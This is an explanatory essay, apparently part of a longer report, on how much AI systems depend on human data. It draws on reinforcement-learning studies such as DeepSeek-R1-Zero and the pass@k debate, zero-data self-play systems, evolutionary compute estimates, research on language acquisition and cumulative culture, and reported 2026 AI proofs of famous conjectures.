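DeepSeek-R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights that DeepSeek had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mainly from web pages and e-books. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses "zero" to mean applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained model, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. The name DeepSeek-R1-Zero can wrongly suggest that the model started from random weights.

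The base model contributed a great deal. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would score about 0.1%, but the model scored 15.6% before reinforcement learning began. General knowledge changed little afterwards. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the base model scored 87.1% and R1-Zero scored 88.8%. Reinforcement learning took about 101,000 GPU-hours, which is about 4% of the 2.7 million or so hours on the same type of chip that DeepSeek's technical report gives for pretraining the base model.

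DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. They also found that some of the web pages in that text contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned its long reasoning from another AI system.

To test that, the team used Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary fine-tuned version. On the 2025 contest, held after the model's release, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve reasoning in a model that never saw a reasoning model's output, although this model had also learned from human text.

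### Reasoning in two languages

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within a chain of reasoning. DeepSeek attributes this to the base model, whose training text was mostly in those two languages. The reward did not depend on whether a person could follow the reasoning, so it did not discourage the switching.

In a separate test on a smaller model, the language mixing steadily worsened as reinforcement learning continued. The researchers then added a reward for the proportion of words in the intended language. This kept the language consistent and left accuracy in mathematics about the same, but slightly reduced coding performance. The mixing had made the model's conventions only mildly more alien, since a bilingual reader could still follow both languages.

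DeepSeek made its main product, R1, easier to read by using more human data. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, a language model produced similar examples, and people checked the results. Fine-tuning the base model on a few thousand of these examples and then applying reinforcement learning gave an intermediate model that followed instructions better than R1-Zero but scored only 59.0% on the AIME, which DeepSeek attributes to the small number of examples. Further training produced R1, which scored 79.8% on the AIME, slightly above R1-Zero, and did much better at coding and general requests. But R1-Zero did better on a 2024 Chinese olympiad contest, scoring 88.1% to R1's 78.8%.

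The contest result gives some support to DeepSeek's view that human patterns of reasoning can restrict a model's exploration. It is weak evidence for the strong version of the cap because it comes from one contest and the two models differed in many parts of their training. Both also started from the same base model, which was trained on human data, so the result concerns only imitation late in training.

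### The pass@k dispute

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked whether models like R1-Zero can solve any problems that their base models cannot. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will almost always fail on a single try, but its chance of at least one success in 256 attempts is 1 − 0.99<sup>256</sup>, or about 92%.

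Yue and colleagues compared several base models, with 7 billion to 32 billion weights, to versions trained with reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The base model also already gave reasonable probability to the solutions that the trained model wrote. They conclude that current methods help a model find its base model's solutions more reliably but narrow the range of problems it can solve.

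Lucky guesses do not explain the result. The researchers read the reasoning behind the models' correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The base model solved 25 of these and gave at least one valid argument for 24. The model trained with reinforcement learning also solved 25 and gave a valid argument for 23.

Training can raise a model's average success rate while shrinking the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A on 30% of attempts and problem B on 1%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to 0.01%. The average success rate on one attempt rises from 15.5% to about 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 96% to 51%. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a similar explanation, in which training helps when the model's most common answer is correct and does harm when the correct answer is present but rarer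 than a wrong one.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger one, can extend the range of problems it can solve. DeepSeek's results also favour imitation for smaller models. A base model with 32 billion weights scored 47.0% on the AIME after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, and 72.6% when it was instead trained to imitate R1's answers. Imitation can therefore be an accelerant even when a machine wrote the demonstrations.

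### Replies and the 2026 studies

Researchers who work on prolonged reinforcement learning, including those on the 2025 ProRL project, reply that such comparisons stop training too early. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) summarizes their view that unfamiliar tasks and enough training time can lead a model to new solutions. The other side argues that reinforcement learning can only reweight what the base model already produces. In one formal version of this argument, a base model that cannot generate any correct answer cannot improve at all.

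The formal argument is sound but weaker than it seems, because a language model gives every token some probability, however small, so no finite answer is strictly impossible for it. Yue and colleagues note that even random sampling would find a correct solution after an astronomical number of attempts. Saying that an ability was "already in the base" can therefore mean only that the base model would show it within some practical number of attempts, and whether that is true depends on the number chosen.

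*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model can go beyond that number without learning any new kind of step. The chances of getting each step right multiply, as they did for the 50-token answer. If a base model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes a 100-step argument about once in 38,000 attempts, and its pass@256 is below 1%. If practice on shorter problems raises its per-step accuracy to 99%, it completes the same argument on 37% of attempts. The base model could already do each step but would almost never have completed the whole argument, so whether to call the improvement "new reasoning" or "sharpening" is largely a matter of preference.

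*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems instead of averages. Some problems that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. The model lost the ability to solve others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains as training continued. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on problems that the model already solved more often could lower pass@256. Since gains and losses can occur together, a falling average doesn't prove that reinforcement learning has added nothing.

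A smaller study from November 2026, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026), found no narrowing. It followed a model with one billion weights through 13 stages of reinforcement learning. The model's first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta also trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from the model's internal activity, and these became no more accurate as training progressed. They conclude that the knowledge was already in the base model. For GSM8K, the starting pass@256 of 94.5% supports this conclusion, but it also left little room for the model to learn to solve new problems, and training had only a small effect on first-attempt accuracy.

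These studies largely settle the narrow point that reinforcement learning can enable a model to solve some problems that its base model fails to solve in hundreds of attempts. They do not show how far beyond the base model it can take a model. All the models had learned from human text, so the dispute is about whether the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, rather than whether human data is necessary.

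### What reinforcement learning needs from a base

The same kind of reward works far better on some base models than on others. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, which consistently failed to improve on the AIME and began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. Models with 32 billion weights or more improved substantially, so DeepSeek recommends large base models. But Qwen2-Math-7B also improved, so size cannot be the whole explanation. It had trained on a great deal of mathematics, which may have made up for its small size.

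Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), looked for the missing ingredient. They applied identical reinforcement learning to two models of about the same size, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. The task was Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. The Qwen model reached about 60% accuracy and the Llama model about 30%. Before training, Qwen already showed more of four habits:

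- checking its results
- abandoning approaches that weren't working
- setting intermediate goals
- working backwards from the target

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on a few examples of these habits, after which reinforcement learning brought it up to Qwen's level. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones. Llama also improved much more after further pretraining on mathematical web text that the team had selected and rewritten to contain more of the habits. Llama had therefore lacked the habits, which human text can supply, rather than the solutions.

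Real pretraining data is too large and varied for anyone to know exactly what a base model was trained on. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Zhang and colleagues avoided this difficulty by pretraining models on generated reasoning problems, each with a known number of steps. They varied the problems used in pretraining and in reinforcement learning, and the share of computing that went to mid-training, the stage between the two. Reinforcement learning increased the range of problems a model could solve within 128 attempts, but only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the new problems were slightly beyond what the model could already solve. The model could apply its skills in a different type of setting if about 1% of the pretraining data had used that setting, but not if almost none had. For the same total computing,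 adding mid-training worked better than reinforcement learning alone.

This helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed, since some had tested problems too easy or too hard for their base models. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that can already perform relevant steps, but the model need not learn those steps from human text. The base models in this experiment learned them from a problem generator. People can write such a generator for arithmetic, but it is much less clear how they could write one for history or negotiation.

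When Zeng and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to pretrained models using only general, open-ended requests, such as writing and conversation, step-by-step reasoning rarely appeared. A separate model scored the answers, and training made them longer without increasing the reasoning. When the researchers added mathematics and science problems with checkable answers, along with penalties for excessive length, the models developed reasoning that carried over to general requests. But the scoring model was a language model that the researchers had fine-tuned to reflect human preferences, so the reward, like the pretrained models, depended on human data.

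*R³* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar need in one of two robot tasks. The team trained models that take in images and text to give instructions to a robot's controller. Open models small enough for real-time use reasoned too shallowly about arranging blocks on a table, often assuming that the previous instruction had worked. The team therefore trained one to imitate the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Flash before applying reinforcement learning. For packing groceries in simulation, they skipped this step, and reinforcement learning alone still beat imitation of instructions without reasoning. But the model was still rewarded for matching instructions that came from recordings of human operators.

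### Systems that use "zero data"

Several projects have removed human-written problems from the reinforcement learning stage. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers, in subjects from algebra to logic. The programs can produce endless new puzzles and adjust their difficulty. In one test, a model learned to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and moving to longer ones when its accuracy passed 70%. It learned faster and finished with better results than a model that practised on all lengths from the start.

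Training on generated algorithm puzzles raised a Qwen model's accuracy on geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%, and on algebra from 23.8% to 52.9%, although it had practised neither. The skills it learned were therefore fairly general. On games, training raised accuracy from 0.0% to 3.3%, which the researchers take as a sign of an entirely new ability. But each test had only 50 problems, so the gain is one or two more correct answers.

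The starting model mattered here too. Training on generated mathematics raised the Qwen model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 48.5% to 58.2%. The score of a similarly sized Llama model, given somewhat more training, rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%. The puzzles contain little human data, but both models had already learned from human text and from examples of good answers.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained a single model both to propose short programming tasks and to solve them. The tasks were to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fits some examples. Running the code showed whether an answer was right, so the model needed no human problems or solutions at this stage. It still outperformed models trained on tens of thousands of human-selected problems. But it started from Qwen2.5,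 which Alibaba had pretrained on about 18 trillion tokens and which could already read and write Python.

R-Zero, which Huang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses two copies of a base model. One copy is rewarded for generating mathematics questions on which the other's answers are about evenly divided. The second copy then trains on its own most common answer to each question as though it were correct. Scores in mathematics and general reasoning improved, but as the questions got harder, the share of correct labels fell from about 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. R-Zero depends even more on the human data behind its base model, because nothing outside the model checks the answers. Training on the most common answer helps only because pretraining has made that answer right more often than not.

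"Zero data" is therefore accurate only for the last stage of training. Both systems are good evidence that once a model has learned from human data, people don't need to write every exercise for it.

### AlphaProof and Minimo

Formal mathematics allows a cleaner comparison, because a proof checker can confirm every step. AlphaProof writes proofs in the formal language Lean. Google DeepMind pretrained its network on code and mathematical text and fine-tuned it on human proofs. To supply problems for reinforcement learning, a language model translated about a million human-written problems into some 80 million formal statements, often producing several versions of the same problem. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from the proofs it found. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems.

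AlphaProof thus used human data both to learn how to prove things and to choose what to prove. Nearly all true formal statements are trivial or pointless, but human problems directed the program towards those that mathematicians find worthwhile. These problems also ranged from easy to hard, which gave the program a natural curriculum.

Minimo, which Poesia, Broman and colleagues described in *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), uses neither. It starts with the axioms of propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory and a small language model with random weights. The model suggests conjectures and guides the search for their proofs. The system allows it to write only well-formed statements, so even an untrained model produces something it can try to prove. It learns to favour conjectures that it finds difficult but can prove. Failed searches are also useful, because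 any statement the search reached becomes a new theorem with a known proof.

With training, Minimo proposed harder conjectures and became better at proving them. It also proved more theorems from human sources, including a logic textbook, although it had not trained on them. This is evidence that a language model can begin to learn mathematical reasoning without human examples. But people still chose the axioms and designed the formal language, and the theorems Minimo proved were elementary compared with olympiad problems. Minimo also used far less compute than AlphaProof, so the gap between their results doesn't measure how much human data helps. A fair test would give a system like Minimo as much compute as AlphaProof had.

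### Reinforcement learning from random weights

Cowsik and colleagues note that most earlier self-play work on language models, apart from Minimo, began with pretrained models. Their own system is the clearest attempt from 2026 to start without one. In it, a generator writes programs for a learner to predict. The generator learned partly by reinforcement and partly by imitating its own best programs. To check that the generator improved, the researchers trained fresh models on programs from different stages of its development. Models trained on later programs were better at predicting text, sound and images.

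The generator could start from scratch because it chose among only 19 symbols and every string it could write was a program that would run. Its reward was also graded, so one random program could earn more than another before any of them was good. The early Fibonacci program showed that the generator's progress under reinforcement did not come from lucky draws alone. But reinforcement trained only the generator, while the learner used ordinary next-token prediction, and neither learned to hold a conversation or answer a question in English.

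AlphaZero's method has been hard to apply to ordinary language, even with models trained on trillions of tokens. DeepSeek tried to improve a pretrained model by having it search through possible continuations and then training it on the answers it found. There were too many possible continuations, and limiting the search left the model stuck on mediocre answers. DeepSeek also struggled to train a network to judge unfinished answers. AlphaGo's successors had relied on a similar network. Search helped the model answer questions, but it didn't produce the cycle of steady improvement seen in Go.

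This problem would be harder for a model learning English from random weights. Minimo's conjectures and Cowsik's programs were valid from the start, but almost no random string of tokens is an English sentence. A checker could give partial credit for nearly grammatical English, but its builders would have to base it on human text or judges.

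## Evidence from evolution, childhood and culture

General intelligence has arisen at least once without human data. A billion years ago nothing on Earth had a nervous system, and natural selection has since produced people, who had no earlier intelligence to copy. Nobody chose the environment, set a reward or arranged a curriculum for this process. Unless brains do something that no computer could reproduce, a long enough simulation of the same process would also produce general intelligence, so human data is not necessary in principle.

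This existence argument says much less about whether anyone could afford to do without it.

### How much our own existence can show

The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that since blind evolution produced human intelligence, engineers could probably match it within this century. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) object that people would look back on a successful history however improbable it was. Even if evolution produced human-level intelligence on only one in 10<sup>1000</sup> planets with life, anyone able to consider the odds would live on one of those planets. In that case, a simulated Earth would almost certainly not produce such intelligence, and programmers would have to simulate vast numbers of planets to get one success.

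How strongly our existence suggests that intelligence evolves easily depends on an unsettled question about probability. The self-sampling assumption is that people should reason as if they were a random draw from all observers of their kind. Every evolved observer comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so on this view the fact that it evolved here is no evidence of how difficult that was. The self-indication assumption adds that a person's own existence favours hypotheses on which many observers exist. Someone who began undecided between easy evolution and the one-in-10<sup>1000</sup> case should then favour easy evolution by 10<sup>1000</sup> to 1. Shulman and Bostrom grant that such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence may seem objectionable. The same assumption also implies that anyone who gives some probability to a world with infinitely many observers like them should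 be certain they live in one.

Those who reject the self-indication assumption have to look at the details of evolutionary history. The selection effect guarantees that intelligence evolved among our ancestors, but not that anything like it evolved elsewhere. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows also make tools. One called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Abilities that evolved several times can't be extremely improbable once simple nervous systems exist. But nervous systems evolved only once, and so did human-level intelligence, though the first species to reach that level may have prevented others from following.

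The timing is informative too. Suppose evolution had to pass n "hard steps", each so improbable that it would usually take longer than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them by time t is then proportional to t<sup>n</sup>. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may remain habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among planets that produce intelligence at all, the share that do so as early as Earth did is therefore

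(4.5 / 5.6)<sup>n</sup>.

That probability is 80% for one hard step, about 22% for seven and less than one in a billion for a hundred. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. This counts against the idea that evolution depended on luck at every stage, but it doesn't limit how improbable a single step could have been.

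### The cost of repeating evolution

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Cotra (2020) estimated how much computation the evolutionary route would take. She assumed that nervous systems have existed for about 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, that about 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at any moment, and that the average one had a nervous system like a nematode worm's, equivalent to some 10,000 arithmetic operations a second. Multiplying the three gives 10<sup>41</sup> operations, which she calls the evolution anchor.

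Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate by counting neurons. They assumed 10<sup>25</sup> neurons over a billion years and concluded that simulating them in one year would take 10<sup>31</sup> to 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second. Their own inputs give a lower end nearer 10<sup>34</sup>, which puts the year's total between about 3 × 10<sup>41</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>51</sup> operations. Cotra's figure is at the low end of that range.

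According to the research institute Epoch AI, the largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The evolution anchor is 200 trillion times as large. Other leading models may have used fewer operations. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) cites *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) as saying that Anthropic's frontier models have mostly used no more than 10<sup>26</sup>. A reply in the thread notes that the largest could still have used more.

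Repeating evolution neuron by neuron is impractical. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule. At that efficiency, the 10<sup>41</sup> operations needed would consume more energy than the world would use in 100 million years at today's rate.

Some of the 200 trillion, though, comes from human design rather than human data. Grok 4's developers used a training procedure that calculates which way to adjust every weight, whereas evolution makes random changes and keeps the ones that survive. A system that learned without human data could use the same procedure, as AlphaGo Zero did.

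Evolution also wasn't optimizing for intelligence. Much of the selection was for other things, such as success in the contest between immune systems and parasites, and mutations that had always been lethal kept occurring. Cotra adds that the number of animals depended on how many an ecological niche could support, which was probably far more than an efficient search would need. Shulman and Bostrom think a designer could save many orders of magnitude but can't say whether it would be 5, 10 or 25, a range too wide to help a laboratory decide whether to try. Saving five would reduce 10<sup>41</sup> operations to 10<sup>36</sup>, still two billion times the number used to train Grok 4. Saving twenty-five would reduce them to 10<sup>16</sup>, which a single H100 could perform in about ten seconds.

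The anchor might even be too low. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (2022) objects that it counts the computation needed to simulate the animals' neurons but not their complex environment, which could add many orders of magnitude. Shulman and Bostrom had considered this extra computation and thought that an artificial environment designed to reward abstract reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. This is again the dispute between "easy paths" and "hard paths", which evolution can't settle because it ran in only one world.

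Cotra estimated only about a 10% chance that the methods of 2020 would need more computation than the evolution anchor. One of her reasons is that AlphaStar's training run used less computation than the animal kingdom performs in one second, yet AlphaStar could do far more than the earliest animals with neurons. This is a fair point about human engineering, but it is weaker evidence about learning from scratch, because AlphaStar's training began with human games.

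The estimate for an individual brain is much smaller. Cotra estimates that a brain performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, or 10<sup>24</sup> between birth and the age of 32, which is one five-hundredth of the computation used to train Grok 4. People also learn from far less text. If a child takes in 100 million words while growing up, a model trained on 10 trillion tokens gets about 100,000 times as much language. So it is possible to learn from very little human data by current standards, and models may need huge datasets partly because they learn in a worse way. But a child starts with an evolved brain and grows up among people, so 10<sup>24</sup> operations is not the computation needed to learn from scratch either.

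### Pretraining as "crappy evolution"

Evolution and human data may both give a learner a good starting point. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and later led Tesla's self-driving project, argued this to Patel in October 2025, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that a newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, using an ability that evolution built in and that it can't have learned by reinforcement. AI developers don't know how to run evolution, so they train models to imitate internet documents, which also produces a system with a lot of knowledge and ability already in place. He called pretraining "crappy evolution", the version that is practical with present technology.

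He had tried starting without it at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys more or less at random and earned rewards too rarely to learn. He now thinks the project came years too early. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model.

Patel replied that evolution gives an animal a way to find knowledge rather than the knowledge itself. The size of the genome supports him, since Cotra puts it at 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits, while a human brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> synapses. That is one bit for every 17,000 synapses, so genes can't specify the connections one by one. The weights of DeepSeek-V3, at one byte each, would take up nearly 900 times as much space as the genome. Genes can still encode some behaviour compactly, as the zebra shows, but the genome is too small to hold anything like the contents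 of the internet.

Karpathy largely accepted this and distinguished the facts a model picks up in pretraining from the general procedures it develops, such as the ability to learn a new task from examples in its prompt. He thinks the facts may hold models back, because models rely on them too much and do badly on anything unlike what is on the internet. He would like to remove the knowledge and keep what he calls a "cognitive core".

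If he is right, the valuable part of human text is the part that could most plausibly come from another source. Cowsik and colleagues sought much the same thing with a self-taught program generator, which produced some "universal" skills without any text. The comparison with evolution therefore explains why a system needs a good starting point, but not why that starting point must be made of human writing.

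### Minds that grow up without a language

Human childhood offers a different kind of test, because some people grow up with an evolved brain but little access to what others know. Most deaf children have hearing parents, and some of these children reach school age or later without a language they can perceive, though their families care for them in every other way.

Mayberry, Lock and Kazmi (2002), in *Linguistic ability and early language exposure*, compared deaf adults who had all learned American Sign Language late. Some were born deaf and had little language before that, while others were born hearing and learned to speak before they lost their hearing. The second group did much better in sign language, even though their first language had been spoken. Early experience of one language evidently prepares a person to learn another, and people who miss it don't fully catch up. Pretraining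 also makes later learning easier for a neural network, but the similarity is limited because a child's brain loses flexibility with age and a network has no comparable developmental schedule.

The effects reach beyond grammar. In *Number without a language model* (2011), Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues studied deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with gestures they had invented themselves. They had jobs and handled money, but they could match and report the number of objects accurately only for sets of up to three, and only approximately for larger sets. People apparently don't learn exact counting just by living among others who count. They need a sequence of number words or signs, which other people invented.

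Yet these adults were clearly intelligent. They earned a living, made friends and devised their own ways of communicating, and no other animal does all three. Evidence from the brain also suggests that people can think without language. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review brain scans in which the areas that process language stay largely inactive while people do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer code. Some people who have lost most of their language to a stroke can still do sums, play chess and reason about cause and effect.

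This shows that an adult can reason without using language at the time, but not that the adult could have learned to reason so well without it. A chess player with brain damage, for example, learned chess from other people decades earlier. Fedorenko and her colleagues regard language as a powerful way of passing on cultural knowledge. For AI, their findings weaken the idea that thought must consist of words but leave open how much of its content has to come from others.

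### The case for cumulative culture

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that people owe their dominance less to individual intelligence than to cumulative culture, in which each generation learns what earlier ones worked out and adds a little. One of his examples is the expedition of Burke and Wills, who ran short of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people lived partly on nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless properly prepared. Burke and Wills ate it without following the whole procedure, weakened and died, although they were capable adults with a strong motive to solve the problem. A third man, John King, survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

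Henrich also draws on an experiment by Herrmann and colleagues (2007), who gave the same tests to chimpanzees and two-year-old children. The children were no better overall at tasks about space, quantity and cause, but they were far better at learning from a demonstration. On this view, evolution in the last few million years mainly added an ability to learn what others know.

Sutton disagrees about what is difficult. Patel quotes him as saying that a machine as intelligent as a squirrel would be most of the way to AGI. Patel also relays an argument from Carl Shulman and the writer Gwern that birds evolved much the same kind of scalable brain as primates, but a bird with a much bigger brain couldn't fly. Humans had hands, which made each increase in intelligence worthwhile. If so, a good learning algorithm with more computing power might become much more intelligent before it needed a culture.

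Henrich's critics in anthropology and psychology accept that culture accumulates but question how. Henrich argued that the Tasmanians lost complex tools after rising seas cut them off from Australia, because too few people remained to maintain the skills. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, were not convinced by the archaeological evidence that population size has this effect. Osiurak and Reynaud (2020), in *The elephant in the room*, argue that technology accumulates because individual humans can reason about how objects work, an ability that copying depends on.

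An experiment by Derex and colleagues (2019) supports Henrich's view. Volunteers took turns adjusting weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, and each saw the previous person's final settings. The wheels got faster along each chain of volunteers, but the volunteers' understanding of why did not improve. The wheel had only four movable weights, though, and adjustment without understanding may achieve little with something as complex as a steam engine. Neither side's evidence suggests that a person could reinvent modern knowledge alone.

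### Building a culture instead of copying one

Even if Henrich is entirely right, a mind that needs a culture does not have to copy an existing one. The first humans had no writings to learn from, and their descendants produced everything in today's training data through observation, trial and error, and learning from one another.

Nicaraguan Sign Language shows part of this process happening quickly. Until the late 1970s most deaf Nicaraguans had little contact with one another. New schools in Managua then brought hundreds of deaf children together. Their teachers had little success teaching them spoken Spanish, but the children began signing among themselves. Within a few years the younger ones had turned a collection of gestures into a language.

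Senghas, Kita and Özyürek (2004), in *Children Creating Core Properties of Language*, asked signers to describe a cartoon in which a cat rolls down a steep street. Hearing Nicaraguans' gestures showed the rolling and the descent in a single movement. Signers who had joined the community later tended more than its founders to use one sign for rolling and another for descending, which let them recombine each with other signs. The children had therefore introduced a basic feature of language that was mostly missing from the signing they learned from.

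The new language also seems to have helped its users think about other minds. Pyers and Senghas (2009) found that the founders, by then adults, were worse than younger signers at predicting what a person with a mistaken belief would do. Two years later, after learning more signs for thinking and knowing, the founders had improved.

This is good evidence that a group can create a language without a complete one to imitate. But the children had families who gestured to them, teachers who ran a school, a society full of tools and customs, and brains that evolved in a species with language, so they weren't learning from scratch.

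A population of machines would need far more computation, and human history allows a crude estimate of how much. Roughly 100 billion people have ever been born. If each had performed Cotra's 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the total would be 10<sup>35</sup>, a millionth of the evolution anchor but 200 million times the computation used to train Grok 4. Most of those people spent their lives getting food and rediscovering what others already knew, so the real requirement could be much lower. The figure also assumes a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which no one has.

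Time may matter more than computing power. Patel repeats an argument by the AI researcher Quintin Pope that humans had roughly modern brains 60,000 years ago but took another 50,000 years to reach agriculture, because they first had to build the means of accumulating knowledge. Machines could copy what one of them had learned to all the others in seconds, which would greatly speed up mathematics. But machines that had to discover farming or medicine for themselves would still have to wait for crops to grow and patients to recover. Karpathy said in October 2025 that language models had no real culture of their own, even with human text to build on, and asked why no model yet wrote books for other models.

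Such a culture might also turn out very unlike ours. Fehér and colleagues (2009) raised young zebra finches with a tutor that had grown up in isolation and sang abnormally. Each generation copied its tutors imperfectly, and within three or four generations the song was close to that of wild finches. The birds recovered the normal song because they had inherited a bias towards it. If machines had no such bias, only their designers and environment could push their conventions towards human ones.

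## What frontier systems and new laboratories show

The leading AI companies have not tried to grow a machine culture from nothing. They begin with records of the human one.

### Human data in current practice

Every leading general system with published documentation was pretrained on human data. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that developers' many methods mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Kaplan, at Anthropic, likewise describes pretraining on text followed by reinforcement learning.

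The later stages of training also use people's work. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. The start-up Mechanize turns existing software into reinforcement learning tasks, in which an AI might have to rebuild a program that people wrote. Even if the AI never sees the original code, the original program determines what counts as success.

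This shared practice shows that human data is useful, but not that it is necessary. A company racing its competitors would start from human text whether learning from scratch took twice the resources, took 10<sup>30</sup> times the resources or was impossible.

Experiments can provide more evidence of how useful the text is. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model design and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on different combinations of design and text. By 2025, better data had cut the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better designs by a factor of 3.7. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The 2025 collections drew on the whole web and used more sophisticated filters, such as a classifier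 trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

These were small training runs, and Patel and Han think large models may gain less from careful filtering because they have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. All the runs also used human text, so the factor of 12 compares ordinary human text with better human text and doesn't measure how much would be lost without any.

### Proofs that nobody had written

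Silver and Sutton pointed out in a 2025 essay that existing records don't contain theorems people have yet to discover. In the autumn of 2026, systems first trained on human text proved three famous conjectures.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture on 6 October. The result limits how well any fast method can approximate many optimisation problems. One such problem is to split a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum. The theorem implies that no fast method can guarantee more, unless every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve.

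On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI proofs that VP ≠ VNP, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum of products, and the determinant is the same sum with half the products subtracted instead of added. A computer can find the determinant of a 100-by-100 table in under a million arithmetic steps. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how irregularly the prime numbers are spread, also appeared that month.

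These results refute the claim that a system starting from human text can't go beyond what people have recorded. At least one was more than a rearrangement of known techniques. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for years, said its proof invents a completely new construction.

These results don't refute the mild version of the cap, which concerns pure imitation, because OpenAI and Anthropic also train their models by reinforcement learning. The strong version looks much less plausible, at least in mathematics, since starting from human data did not stop these systems from solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. But nobody has built an equally large system without human data, and such a system might have found the proofs sooner.

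People also supplied the questions. Each conjecture came with its definitions and a large literature of partial results. Proving a statement about prime numbers is different from inventing the idea of a prime number. In an interview with Sequoia Capital, Javed, Sutton's co-founder at Oak Lab, describes a related limit, that current systems entirely lack the ability to form new abstractions and plan with them. Moshkovitz's remark is evidence against that claim within mathematics, but the proofs do not test it in other fields.

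### The share due to reinforcement learning

It is hard to tell how much of this progress came from human data and how much from reinforcement learning and search, because companies improve all three at once. One pair of OpenAI models comes close to a controlled comparison. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss (the average error in predicting unseen data). GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

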